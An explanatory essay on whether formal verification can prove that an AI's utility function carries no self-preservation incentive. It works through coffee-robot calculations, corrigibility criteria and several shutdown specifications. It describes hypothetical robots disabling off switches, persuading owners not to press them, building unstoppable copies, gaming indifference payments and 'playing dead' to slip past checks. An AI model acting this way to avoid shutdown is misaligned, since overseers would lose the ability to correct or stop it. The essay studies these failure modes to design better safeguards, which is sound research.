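# Can formal verification show that an AI system's utility function contains no self-preservation incentives?

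## What the question asks, and what a formal proof consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. Engineers use it on processors, operating-system kernels and railway signalling, where testing samples some of the situations that can arise and a proof covers every situation that a stated model allows. It is harder to say whether a proof could show that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has no self-preservation incentive, meaning that it has nothing to gain from keeping people from switching it off. People usually ask whether the system's utility function, the rule that scores outcomes for it, contains such an incentive. That wording is slightly misleading because the incentive mostly comes from a goal, a model of the world and a method of planning acting together. Even a goal that looks harmless on paper can be enough to produce it.

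### Goals, policies and means

A utility function gives every outcome a number. The system that uses it, called an *agent*, tries to make that number as large as possible on average. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, traces this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* from Arnauld in 1662, through Daniel Bernoulli's notion of utility in 1738, to the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. He calls the approach that grew out of it the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and build a machine whose actions they can expect to achieve it.

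A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual way to model an agent's situation. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, so the agent can ignore how it got there. The utility of a run is the sum of its rewards, though many versions discount later rewards. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected utility.

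People want some things for their own sake and others as a means. Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* gives the example of a distance runner whose terminal goal is to complete a marathon and whose instrumental goals include buying new trainers and building up stamina. An instrumental goal doesn't have to appear in the utility function. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, make the distinction precise. They divide the world into regions and call an agent indifferent to a region when its utility stays the same whatever state that region is in. The agent acts in such a region only for the sake of what it can then achieve elsewhere. An off switch can be such a region, so an agent may place no value on the switch's position and still have a reason to interfere with it.

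### Where the worry comes from

The standard form of the argument comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) held that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain tendencies, including self-protection. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, so his thesis leaves room for designs that avoid them. His example was a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of the accompanying talk, Omohundro (2009) reasons that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so actions that let someone turn it off have very low utility for the robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds that if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, and a utility function that counts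 chess wins attaches no penalty to murder.

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Russell described a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee, which gives it a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. He wrote that self-preservation follows from the fact that a dead machine cannot achieve its purpose, and that it is neither innate nor put there by anyone. Russell (2017) summarized the point on a workshop slide as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

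Others have argued that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs a self-preservation incentive into it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this view with Omohundro's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares described the arguments up to 2016 as purely philosophical. For their own theorems, they claimed only that Omohundro was right insofar as such simple models apply to reality. Later work proved that, in certain finite models, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. A small calculation can show what the two sides disagree about.

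### The coffee robot

Russell's robot can be modelled as an MDP small enough to solve by hand. Coffee on the desk is worth 10. With probability 0.2, a human presses the off switch before the robot has fetched the coffee, and shutdown, which means no coffee, is worth 0. The robot can also disable the switch before it sets out, for a penalty of 1, say because of the delay.

- Working normally: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
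- Disabling the switch first: 10 − 1 = 9

The robot disables the switch even though its utility function scores the coffee and how late it arrives, and contains no term for survival, the switch or the human.

The same comparison in letters gives the general rule. Let p be the probability of a press, V the value of finishing the task, S the value of shutdown and c the cost of disabling the switch. Working normally is worth (1 − p)V + pS, and disabling is worth V − c. The second exceeds the first exactly when

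p(V − S) > c.

The robot disables the switch when the probability of a press, times the loss from shutdown, exceeds the loss from disabling the switch. Here 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1, so the robot disables it. With these losses, the robot leaves the switch alone if the probability of a press is below 0.1, and is indifferent at exactly 0.1. If disabling the switch involves no loss, the robot disables it whenever there is any chance of a press.

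The left-hand side of the rule is the gain from certain survival, here 2 units. The right-hand side determines only whether the robot acts on that gain. If disabling the switch uses up 3 units, the robot leaves it alone, because it would end up with 7 units instead of 8. It still has the whole incentive, so a proof that it never touches the switch would not prove that it has nothing to gain from certain survival.

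The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Where the change lies | Working normally | Disabling first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 | 9 | disables |
| Press has probability 0.05 | world model | 9.5 | 9 | leaves switch alone |
| Disabling takes longer and costs 3 | world model | 8 | 7 | leaves switch alone |
| Model contains no disabling action | world model | 8 | – | leaves switch alone |
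| Robot counts only the next step's reward | planner | 8 | −1 | leaves switch alone |
| Shutdown is worth 10 | utility function | 10 | 9 | leaves switch alone |

Only the last row changes the utility function. The function is the same in the first five rows, but the robot disables the switch in the first row and not in the next four, so reading the function alone cannot show whether the robot will disable the switch.

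This also shows where the best-known objection to the chess robot fits. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a Dutch research project, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers gave it, the game of chess. Unplugging is not a move in chess, so more computing power will never lead the program to consider it. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which are the fourth row of the table. But the post also grants that a program whose strategies reach beyond the board could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes. The two positions are therefore compatible, because they assume different world models.

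In this example, the press is a chance event, unrelated to whether fetching coffee is a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that sees the human this way never does better by waiting for permission than by choosing the better of acting at once and switching itself off. The result is different in their off-switch game because the press there is evidence about what the human wants.

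### The parts of a proof

*Trustworthy AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, uses the standard notation M ⊨ P, which means that a model M satisfies a property P. M may be a program or an abstract description of a larger system. Wing explains that verifiers often add a description of the environment, E, to make their assumptions about it explicit. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) similarly states that verification certifies that a system S exhibits a property P when operating in an environment E.

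A formal proof therefore has three parts: a system model that describes the agent and its surroundings, a specification that states the property exactly, and an argument that derives the specification from the model. For the coffee robot, the model is the MDP plus the assumption that the robot follows an optimal policy. A specification might read "no optimal policy disables the switch". The argument is the arithmetic, which refutes this specification if the press probability is 0.2 and proves it if the probability is 0.05. Both calculations are correct, but neither establishes how often the human in the actual kitchen presses the switch.

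Much of the difficulty in formal verification lies in writing down what one is trying to prove. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identifies five main challenges for verifying systems that use AI: environment modelling, formal specification, system modelling, computational engines and correct-by-construction design. The first three are part of writing down what is to be proved. There are several established techniques for the proof itself, and three of them matter most for this question.

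*Theorem proving* derives the property from stated assumptions by logical steps that a computer can check. A person usually supplies the main ideas, and software such as Lean or Isabelle accepts a step only if it follows from the steps before it. The rule p(V − S) > c is a small theorem of this type. Once proved, it holds for every press probability and every cost, whereas worked examples could cover only finitely many. Finding a proof for a large system is laborious, and a machine-checked proof can take far longer to write than the program it concerns.

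*Model checking* is automatic. The user supplies a formal model and a specification, and the tool searches all the states of the model for a violation. If it finds one, it returns the steps that lead there. For MDPs, probabilistic model checkers also compute the best expected reward and a policy that achieves it, so for the coffee robot the checker would return the counterexample "disable, then fetch", with an expected utility of 9. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019) notes that the approach is generally easy to explain to stakeholders with no experience of formal methods. Its weakness is that the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables make more than a billion states, and a model of a realistic office would need far more than thirty.

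*Symbolic execution* runs program code on symbols instead of specific values, so each path through the code covers many inputs at once. Suppose the robot's software compares p(V − S) with c and disables the switch if p(V − S) is larger. Ordinary testing would try some numbers. A symbolic execution tool follows both branches, records the condition for taking each, and uses a constraint solver to check whether any values satisfy the condition for disabling the switch. The solver might return p = 0.2, V = 10, S = 0 and c = 1. If no values satisfied the condition, the tool would have shown that no input reaches that branch. Loops are a problem because each further pass opens new paths, and the tool has to stop somewhere.

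### Three things one might verify

"Verify the AI system" can mean at least three different jobs.

The smallest option is to verify the *reward code*, the software that computes the score. For the coffee robot, it might return 10 for a delivered cup, subtract 1 for the delay and return 0 otherwise. A verifier could prove that the code does this on every input and never reads a variable recording whether the robot is running. Both proofs would still hold for the robot that disables its switch. The 8 and the 9 are not in the reward code, because they result from a planner combining that code with a probability of 0.2 and an action that removes the switch.

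A larger job is to verify an *agent that plans explicitly* with a known utility function. Omohundro's slides for Self-Aware Systems' *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014) describe such an agent as having a utility function and a model of the world, choosing the action with the highest expected utility, and updating the model based on what happens. If all of this is specified, one can calculate the self-preservation incentive, so a proof about it is possible in principle. But the proof may no longer apply after the agent updates its model. For example, a robot may pass verification when it assigns a probability of 0.05 to its owner pressing the switch. After seeing its owner reach for the switch a few times, it may raise that probability to 0.2 and prefer to disable the switch, even though its utility function hasn't changed.

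With a *trained network*, the designers use the reward only during training, to adjust millions or billions of numerical weights until the network's outputs score well. They deploy the weights without the reward code, and nobody has written down a world model or planning rule that a verifier could use as M. According to *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), most AI approaches aim to do without a model, while most formal methods require one. *Trustworthy AI* leaves open what one can assert about such a learned component.

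The expected utility theorem applies to systems of any architecture, but it does not prove enough to close the gap for a verifier. Omohundro appeals to it in his talk, where he says he does not care whether a system consists of neural nets or theorem provers, because the same pressures act on all of them. On his account of the theorem, any agent must behave as if it maximized some utility function, or else others can exploit it. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and keep spending money on petrol. The theorem therefore establishes only that some utility function fits the behaviour of an agent that nobody can exploit. That function may not be the one the designers used in training, and the theorem does not rule out exploitable preferences in a given network.

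So a result about the coffee robot's reward code does not extend to a planner that uses the code, because the planner's behavior also depends on its world model. Nor does a result about the planner extend to a network trained on the same reward, because the network may have learned something other than the optimal policy. Its training may never have included the switch, or may have led it to avoid the corridor where the human stands. A proof that one network never outputs the command to disable the switch, over some set of inputs, applies only to those weights and inputs, not to the reward code or the planner. Another round of training on the same reward produces different weights, which need a new proof.

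## Stating the property to be proved

A proof about reward code, a planner or a network needs an exact statement to prove. "The robot gains nothing by preventing people from switching it off" is not exact enough. It can be turned into a formula in several ways, and which robots pass depends on the formula chosen. Each formula also passes at least one robot that its owner would want rejected.

### What people want from an off switch

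Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, drew up the list of requirements from which later definitions start. They imagine an agent with a shutdown button and ask programmers to design its utility function U. The programmers already have a normal goal in mind, U_N, but it is only their first attempt at writing down what they want, so it may be wrong. U should meet five criteria:

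1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues U_N.

The ban on causing a press is there because an agent that would rather be off, and cannot reach its own button, might do damage on purpose so that people press it. The last criterion keeps the agent useful, since a robot that never moves would meet the other four. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five, and they called the criteria intuitive because they were not sure what corrigible behaviour involves.

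The six specifications below each capture part of this list. The test case is the coffee robot. Coffee adds 10 to its utility, disabling the switch subtracts 1, and the chance of a press is 0.2. The results depend on how two terms are defined. Unless stated otherwise, "press" means that the stop signal reaches the robot, and "stopped" refers to that one machine.

### No survival term

Write each outcome as a pair: whether the robot is on or off at the end, and w, everything else about the world. The simplest specification is

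U(w, on) = U(w, off) for every w.

The property holds if the utility function assigns no value to the robot's own operation. The coffee robot's utility function has this property, but the robot still disables its off switch because being shut down would change w by leaving no cup of coffee.

The specification allows the robot that disables its switch, and it also rules out a robot that behaves well. If shutdown is worth 10, the robot leaves the switch alone, but its utility function fails the specification because it gives 10 for being off without coffee and 0 for being on without coffee.

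### Stopping after every press

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and F means "at this step or some later one". The natural way to require obedience is

G(press → F stopped),

or "whenever the button is pressed, the agent eventually stops". Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, a survey, uses the same pattern to introduce the notation. A trace records which statements are true at each step of a run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its traces do.

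"Eventually" sets no deadline, and the formula allows the robot to start up again. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, address both problems by modelling shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave and limiting the expected number of steps to reach them. They accept that an agent can still resist for a while under this definition, as long as it shuts down later.

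A bigger problem is that a robot can satisfy the formula by cutting the wire. No signal arrives after the cut, so "press" is never true, and an if-then statement holds automatically when its first half is never true. Verifiers call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the problem to Beatty and Bryant, who called it "antecedent failure" in 1994. It also gives a definition by Beer and colleagues, in which a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if the result stays the same whatever formula replaces that part.

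For the robot, the check replaces "F stopped" with "false". The new formula, G(press → false), means that no press ever occurs. If the model checker proves that too, the original proof did not depend on the robot stopping. The check takes little computation. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying the security of chips, gives an upper bound of roughly the computation needed for ordinary model checking multiplied by the length of the formula. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now include vacuity checking as a standard step, but nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written tests usually used to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task.

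Passing the vacuity check shows only that a press occurs in at least one run. A robot therefore passes both checks if it cuts the wire six days a week but leaves it alone on Sundays, when nobody wants coffee.

### No influence on the press

A different approach is to require that the robot cannot affect whether a press happens:

P(press | do(a)) = P(press | do(a₀)) for every plan a,

where a₀ is the plan of simply doing the job, and "do" means that someone sets the robot's plan from outside. Cutting the wire lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0, so it violates the equation.

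No single run can show such a violation. Suppose the owner walks towards the switch, the robot remarks that the coffee is nearly ready, and she sits down again. Whether the robot prevented a press depends on what she would have done in a different run, where it said nothing. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* in 2008 for properties that relate several runs. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a trace property as a set of traces, which a system satisfies if all its traces are in the set. It defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, which amounts to a list of permitted systems.

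Computer security has a close relative called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that the actions of a user with high clearance make no difference to what a user with low clearance observes. Here the robot takes the place of the user with high clearance, and the button is what the other user observes. Finkbeiner's formula for a similar security property can be adapted to the robot. With t and t′ for two runs, and e for everything outside the robot's control, including the owner's mood, it becomes

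for all t, t′: G(e in t ↔ e in t′) → G(press in t ↔ press in t′).

In words, if two runs have the same outside circumstances, they have the same presses, whatever the robot does. Formulas that contain only "for all" take comparatively little computation to check. Finkbeiner reports that each switch between "for all" and "there exists" adds another exponential to the complexity of checking. The equation above would also need one of the existing extensions of these logics to probabilities in MDPs.

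The two versions can give different results. The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that keeps the overall probability of a press constant but changes the situations in which presses happen. If the coffee machine is out of order on 20 per cent of mornings, independently of the owner's mood, a robot that doesn't interfere delivers coffee on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of mornings, for an expected utility of 6.4. The robot could instead give up 1 unit of utility to block every press on mornings when the machine works and trigger one on every morning when it doesn't. The probability of a press would still be 0.2, but the robot's expected utility would rise to 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. The equation doesn't reveal this interference, but the formula about pairs of runs does, because it compares mornings on which the machine's condition and the owner's mood are the same.

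Both versions are also too strict, because they forbid the robot from having any influence on whether someone presses its off switch. People have an off switch so that they can respond to what a robot does. If the robot pours coffee over a keyboard, its owner should be more likely to press the switch. A robot that truthfully reports a fault also makes a press more likely.

### No incentive to control the press

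Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask whether the agent gains utility through its influence on the press, not merely whether it has that influence. They use a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with a node for the agent's decision, nodes for utility, and nodes for facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The coffee robot's diagram contains the path decision → press → coffee → utility, and a separate path on which the decision affects utility through the delay.

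An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on the press if it matters to the agent's utility how its decision affects the press, with all other effects of the decision held fixed. Let U(d, B(d′)) be the utility when the robot takes decision d but the press turns out as it would have under d′. The specification "no incentive" is then

E[U(d, B(d′))] = E[U(d, B(d))] for an optimal decision d and every alternative d′.

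The coffee robot's best decision is to disable the switch, which gives an expected utility of 9. If it still lost 1 to the delay, but presses arrived as they would have if it had worked normally, its expected utility would be 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. The difference of 2 equals p(V − S) from the earlier rule. If disabling the switch reduced utility by 3 instead, the robot's best decision would be to work normally, for an expected utility of 8. Working normally with the switch's effect removed would give 10. The difference is still 2, so the robot has the incentive under the definition even though it never touches the switch.

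Everitt and colleagues also proved a test that needs no numbers. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through that variable to utility. The test is sound in the sense that, without such a path, no agent with this diagram has the incentive. It is complete in the sense that, if there is a path, at least one agent with this diagram has the incentive, though not necessarily the one being examined. The robot for which shutdown is worth 10 has no incentive, but it has the same diagram as the ordinary coffee robot, so the test cannot show that the incentive is absent. The test is therefore sound but incomplete as a verifier of individual robots, and no test that uses only the diagram could do better.

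The test suggests redesigning the robot by removing an arrow. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, so it may gain by changing users' opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences. The coffee robot could likewise earn its reward for the cup it would have delivered if nobody had pressed, so that the press has no path to utility.

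The definition of a control incentive excludes side effects by design. If the shortest route to the coffee machine runs over the switch's cable, the redesigned robot may cut the cable without having a control incentive. Everitt and colleagues add that their criteria cannot compare the strength of incentives and require the causal structure to be known in advance. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that an agent can intentionally bring about an outcome only if the same kind of path exists, so the absence of a path also rules out an intention to influence whether the switch is pressed.

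### Equal expected utility after every history

The robot would have nothing to gain from avoiding a press if a press made no difference to how well it expected to do. This gives the specification

E[U | h, press] = E[U | h, no press] for every history h,

where a history is everything the robot has done and observed so far. The coffee robot fails at the start, with 0 on the left and 10 on the right. Setting the value of shutdown to 10 fixes that, but only until something changes. After a delay that costs 1, finishing the job is worth only 9, and if shutdown still pays 10, the robot gains from being switched off. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that is indifferent to shutdown until it wins the lottery. This is why the equation has to hold after every history, and why proposals to meet it use a payment for shutdown that adjusts as the robot goes along.

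The equation compares averages, and an agent can change which cases go into them. Suppose the coffee machine may be out of order on some mornings, and the robot receives a payment that makes the equation true. Normal work is then worth 8 whether or not anyone presses the button. The robot can also spend 1 on a device that presses the button whenever the machine is out of order. With the device, if no press occurs, the machine is working, so the robot expects 10 − 1 = 9, and the payment for shutdown rises to 9 as well. The equation still holds, but the robot prefers to build the device. Soares and colleagues found this loophole and compared it to "managing the news".

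### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, drop the agent's utility function and write the specification in terms of its behaviour and the human's utility, W, with 0 as a neutral level. They also separate the human's request to stop from the event of stopping, which in their definition includes any subagents. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

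- Obedience: P(stop | do(request)) = 1. If the human asked, the system would stop.
- Vigilance: if E[W | k] < E[W if stopped | k], where k is what the human knows, then she makes the request. The agent's policy has to ensure that this holds with probability 1.
- Caution: E[W if stopped] ≥ 0. On average, stopping the system would not leave the human below the neutral level.

The "do" in the obedience condition prevents vacuous proofs. The condition concerns what would happen if the human made a request, so an agent cannot meet it by preventing requests. The caution condition rules out another loophole, where the agent makes itself indispensable. For example, a robot could connect the kitchen's water supply to its own power so that switching the robot off would flood the room. Its owner would then have good reason not to switch it off, and the robot could still meet the other two conditions.

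Carey and Everitt prove from the three conditions that the human does not end up below neutral on average. Whenever stopping would be better for her than continuing, she asks the system to stop (by vigilance) and it does (by obedience). In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So E[W] is at least E[W if stopped], which is at least 0 by caution.

Vigilance and caution are hard to specify because both refer to what is really good for the human. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who could write down W might as well build a machine that maximizes it, which would make instructions much less useful. The specification also applies to an agent and a particular human together, so the same robot may pass with an attentive owner and fail with a distracted one.

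### Four agents and six specifications

Suppose there are four robots, each with a stop button. The first cuts the wire to its button, the second persuades its owner not to press it, the third presses its own button, and the fourth builds a copy of itself without a button, so that the copy will fetch the coffee if someone stops the original. The table shows which of these things a robot could still do while meeting each specification.

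| Specification | Cuts the wire | Talks the human out of pressing | Presses its own button | Builds a copy without a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survival term | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Stops after every press | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Cannot change the probability of a press | excluded | excluded | excluded | possible |
| No control incentive on the press | as a side effect | as a side effect | as a side effect | possible |
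| Equal expected utility after every history | in selected cases | in selected cases | in selected cases | possible |
| Shutdown instructability | excluded | possible if continuing is no worse for the human | possible | excluded |

Some entries depend on what "press" means. If it meant the owner's finger on the button, cutting the wire would violate the temporal formula, because a press would occur and the robot would keep going. Cutting the wire would also pass the test for influence on the press, because the owner's finger would move as before. A verifier who looks only at the robot's software will naturally define "press" as the signal, which appears there as a variable.

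A robot with no survival term may press its own shutdown button if, say, that brings a technician who carries coffee. The "selected cases" come from the trick with the broken machine. An agent can use that trick to block presses in good circumstances and to cause them in bad ones. Shutdown instructability lets a robot press its own button because Carey and Everitt don't count unnecessary but harmless shutdowns as failures.

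The copy passes five of the six specifications. It doesn't change whether anyone presses the button or whether the original machine stops, so formulas about those two events cannot detect it. It passes the equal expected utility specification for a slightly different reason. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with the compensating utility term they examined will not accept even the smallest loss in its normal goal to make its successors obey, so it would leave the button off a helper to save one screw.

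No single row of the table excludes all four robots, and combining rows makes the specification too strict again. A robot that cannot affect the probability of a press and is also shutdown instructable would do none of the four things in the table, but its owner could not use the switch to respond to its behavior. A robot that never moves can meet all six specifications, so usefulness needs a separate requirement.

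### Why an incentive is harder to specify than a behaviour

If the coffee robot's model contains no action for disabling the switch, its diagram has no path from the decision to the press, so the test detects no control incentive. But its expected utility would still rise from 8 to 10 if it were certain to survive. With a longer arm or a network connection, the robot may disable the switch without any change to its utility function.

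Everitt and colleagues have a separate concept that covers this case, the *value of control*. A variable has it if the agent could do better by being allowed to set that variable, whether or not any of its actions can reach it:

(best expected utility if the agent sets the press) − (best expected utility as things are) > 0.

For this robot the difference is 10 − 8 = 2. A self-preservation incentive here means a gain from staying in operation, so "no self-preservation incentive" requires the difference to be zero. This requirement is demanding because, if presses occur with probability p > 0, p(V − S) is zero only when V = S, which again means equal expected utility.

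A behavioural specification covers what a system does with the actions it has. Verifying an incentive also requires knowing what the system would gain from actions it lacks. That requires its utility function, which may not be available for a trained network. Carey and Everitt chose a behavioural definition partly because people can test it without access to the system's internals and without assuming that the system maximizes anything.

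Soares and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive. They argue that if designers penalize deception, an agent that would gain from it still has a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition misses. They consider it unwise to build a system that would resist if it could, even if its designers expect it to fail. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A proof about behaviour is useful as long as the model's list of actions is right, while a proof that there is no incentive would still hold when the list grows.

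### A version with a tolerance

Equal expected utility requires two estimates to match exactly, so a small error in either one breaks the equality. If shutdown should be worth 10 and the designers set it at 9.99, the robot has a tiny incentive to avoid a press of the shutdown button, and the specification rules out even an incentive that small.

The rule for the coffee robot can be extended to allow for errors. Let δ = V − S be the gap between the value of finishing and the value of shutdown. Normal work is worth (1 − p)V + pS, which equals V − pδ. Now suppose an action changes the probability of a press from p to p′ and costs c whether or not the press comes. It leads to V − p′δ − c. The robot's gain from the action is therefore

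(p − p′)δ − c.

If the gap is at most ε in either direction, the gain is at most |p − p′|ε − c. So the robot has no reason to take the action as long as

c ≥ |p − p′|ε.

This covers causing a press as well as preventing one. Suppose p = 0.2 and either action loses the robot 1 unit of utility. Disabling the switch is worthwhile only if 0.2δ is more than 1, which means that shutdown is worth less than 5. Forcing a press raises the probability by 0.8 and is worthwhile only if shutdown is worth more than 11.25. Any value from 5 to 11.25 keeps this robot from doing either, so the designers don't have to hit 10 exactly. Soares and colleagues say in a footnote that, in general, values near the exact one may be enough if manipulation loses a lot of utility, but they have to be closer to it as that loss shrinks.

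The tolerated gap is small when the robot can prevent the press with little loss of utility. If saying one sentence to the owner lowers the robot's utility by 0.01 and is sure to prevent the press, the gap can be at most 0.05. If saying it doesn't lower the robot's utility at all, the tolerance is zero again.

Errors also add up over time. Suppose the robot works for several rounds, earning 10 in each, and a press ends its career. In every round, the payment for shutdown is 0.5 less than what the robot would expect from carrying on. The possibility of a press then costs it 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per round. Cutting the wire once, for 1, pays off if there are more than ten rounds. For an action that changes the probability of a press by up to q in each of T rounds, a sufficient condition is therefore

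c ≥ Tqε.

A specification with a tolerance thus has two parts: the gap is at most ε after every history, and every way of influencing the press requires the robot to give up at least Tqε in utility. The second part depends on facts about the world, such as how easily a person can be persuaded, so inspecting the utility function cannot establish it. Even when both parts hold, the proof shows only that the incentive is too small for the robot to act on, not that it is absent.

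The world model needs a tolerance as well, because the real kitchen will differ from the one in the proof. Gunter and colleagues give such a result for MDPs. Suppose all policies within ε of the best one reach shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar MDP, policies within ε/2 of the best reach it in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided they don't "play dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave again. Gunter and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change to the model can create such a state, and that safety can then be lost abruptly.

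### What the formulas leave out

No accepted formula defines manipulation. Soares and colleagues work with actions that are worse under the agent's normal goal but make its programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. They warn that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Some behavior that fits the description seems honest, such as when an agent takes extra trouble to make sure that a subagent obeys, and its programmers are reassured and don't press the button.

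A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives a harder case. An AI system whose job is to make money for its owner persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such a system. It may be doing its job, or it may be bribing its owner to keep it on. Someone replied that one could look inside the system to see whether it counted a lower chance of the shutdown button being pressed as an advantage. The objection to this was that people can end up with power without consciously aiming for it. Shutdown instructability does not settle the question either. Carey and Everitt note that a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and still satisfy this property, because the human is better off overall.

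Defining "stopped" raises a similar problem. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown signal comes while it is constructing a building. Halting all heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while demolishing the building would keep parts of the agent running for days. Carey and Everitt mention a system running an electricity network, where simply cutting the power may be dangerous.

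It is also unclear what counts as the agent. Carey and Everitt include subagents in their stopping variable, but their formula doesn't specify what the variable covers, so someone has to decide. A copy of the robot presumably counts. It is less clear whether a script that reorders coffee beans counts, or a neighbour the robot has paid to bring a cup at ten. Gunter and colleagues would let a verifier count a shutdown as safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents, though they concede this may be hard to measure in practice.

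Finally, the requirement to build only obedient successors conflicts with the requirement to otherwise pursue the normal goal, because making successors obey takes time and effort. Soares and colleagues could not say how much time and effort an agent should devote to this. There should be some limit, since an agent without one might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still be switched off.

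## Checking an explicit utility function in a finite model

Verification is easiest when an agent's designers have written down its utility function, world model and planning rule, and its world has finitely many states. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, can then calculate whether the agent's best policy interferes with its off switch.

### How a model checker works

The user describes the world in a short program that gives the variables, the actions available in each situation and the probability of each outcome. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists several languages that Storm accepts, including PRISM's. Starting from the initial state, the tool tries every available action, adds each state that the action can lead to, and repeats this for the new states until it finds no more. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*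 (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on First Orchard, a children's game in which the players throw a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the trees. The paper's model of the full game has 22,469 states.

The tool then computes the best value the agent can achieve from each state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the probability-weighted average value of the states it may lead to, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. This gives one Bellman equation per state. The equations are often solved by starting from a rough guess and recomputing all the values until they settle. In First Orchard, players who always choose the best action win with probability 0.6314.

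The tool can also record the best action in each state, which gives an optimal policy. With every choice fixed by the policy, only chance remains, and the user can analyze the resulting model, called a Markov chain. Volk and colleagues took the policy that wins most often and computed its probability of collecting all the cherries before the raven arrived. It was 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy chosen only for collecting cherries. For the off switch, the user would similarly find the best policy for fetching coffee, then compute how likely it is to disable the switch.

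### The coffee robot in the checker

The coffee robot needs only four states: ready, switch disabled, coffee delivered and off. With x for the value of a state, the equations are

x(disabled) = 10

x(ready) = max{0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, x(disabled) − 1} = max{8, 9} = 9.

The checker finds that the best policy reaches the "switch disabled" state with probability 1, and it returns the path there as a counterexample to the specification "no optimal policy disables the switch". If the press probability is 0.05 instead, the first number in the brackets is 9.5 and the same query returns 0. The same utility function therefore meets the specification when the press probability is below the robot's threshold of 0.1 and violates it when the probability is above 0.1.

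At exactly 0.1, both actions are worth 9. Storm still returns a single policy, and Volk and colleagues mention that it makes some of its choices arbitrarily. Even if that policy leaves the switch alone, another optimal policy might disable it. To rule this out, the verifier has to compare the values of the actions and show that disabling the switch is strictly worse wherever an optimal policy could have the chance to do so. Numerical error can affect this comparison. Storm's default tolerance is one in a million, and when Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, the probability of winning First Orchard came out as 0.58 instead of 0.63. Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids such errors but is slower.

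The checker can also compute the value of control over the press. The verifier removes the disabling action and solves the model twice, with the real press probability and with a probability of 0. For p = 0.05 the results are 9.5 and 10. The difference means the robot has an incentive of 0.5 to prevent the press, even though it passes the behavioural check.

### How far ahead the robot looks

Suppose the owner presses the switch with probability 0.02 at each step until the coffee arrives, rather than with a single probability for the whole job. A job of n steps is then worth 10 × 0.98ⁿ to a robot that works normally, while disabling the switch before setting out is still worth 9.

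| Steps in the job | Chance of a press | Working normally | Disabling first | Gain from certain survival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.096 | 9.04 | 9 | 0.96 | leaves switch alone |
| 6 | 0.114 | 8.86 | 9 | 1.14 | disables |
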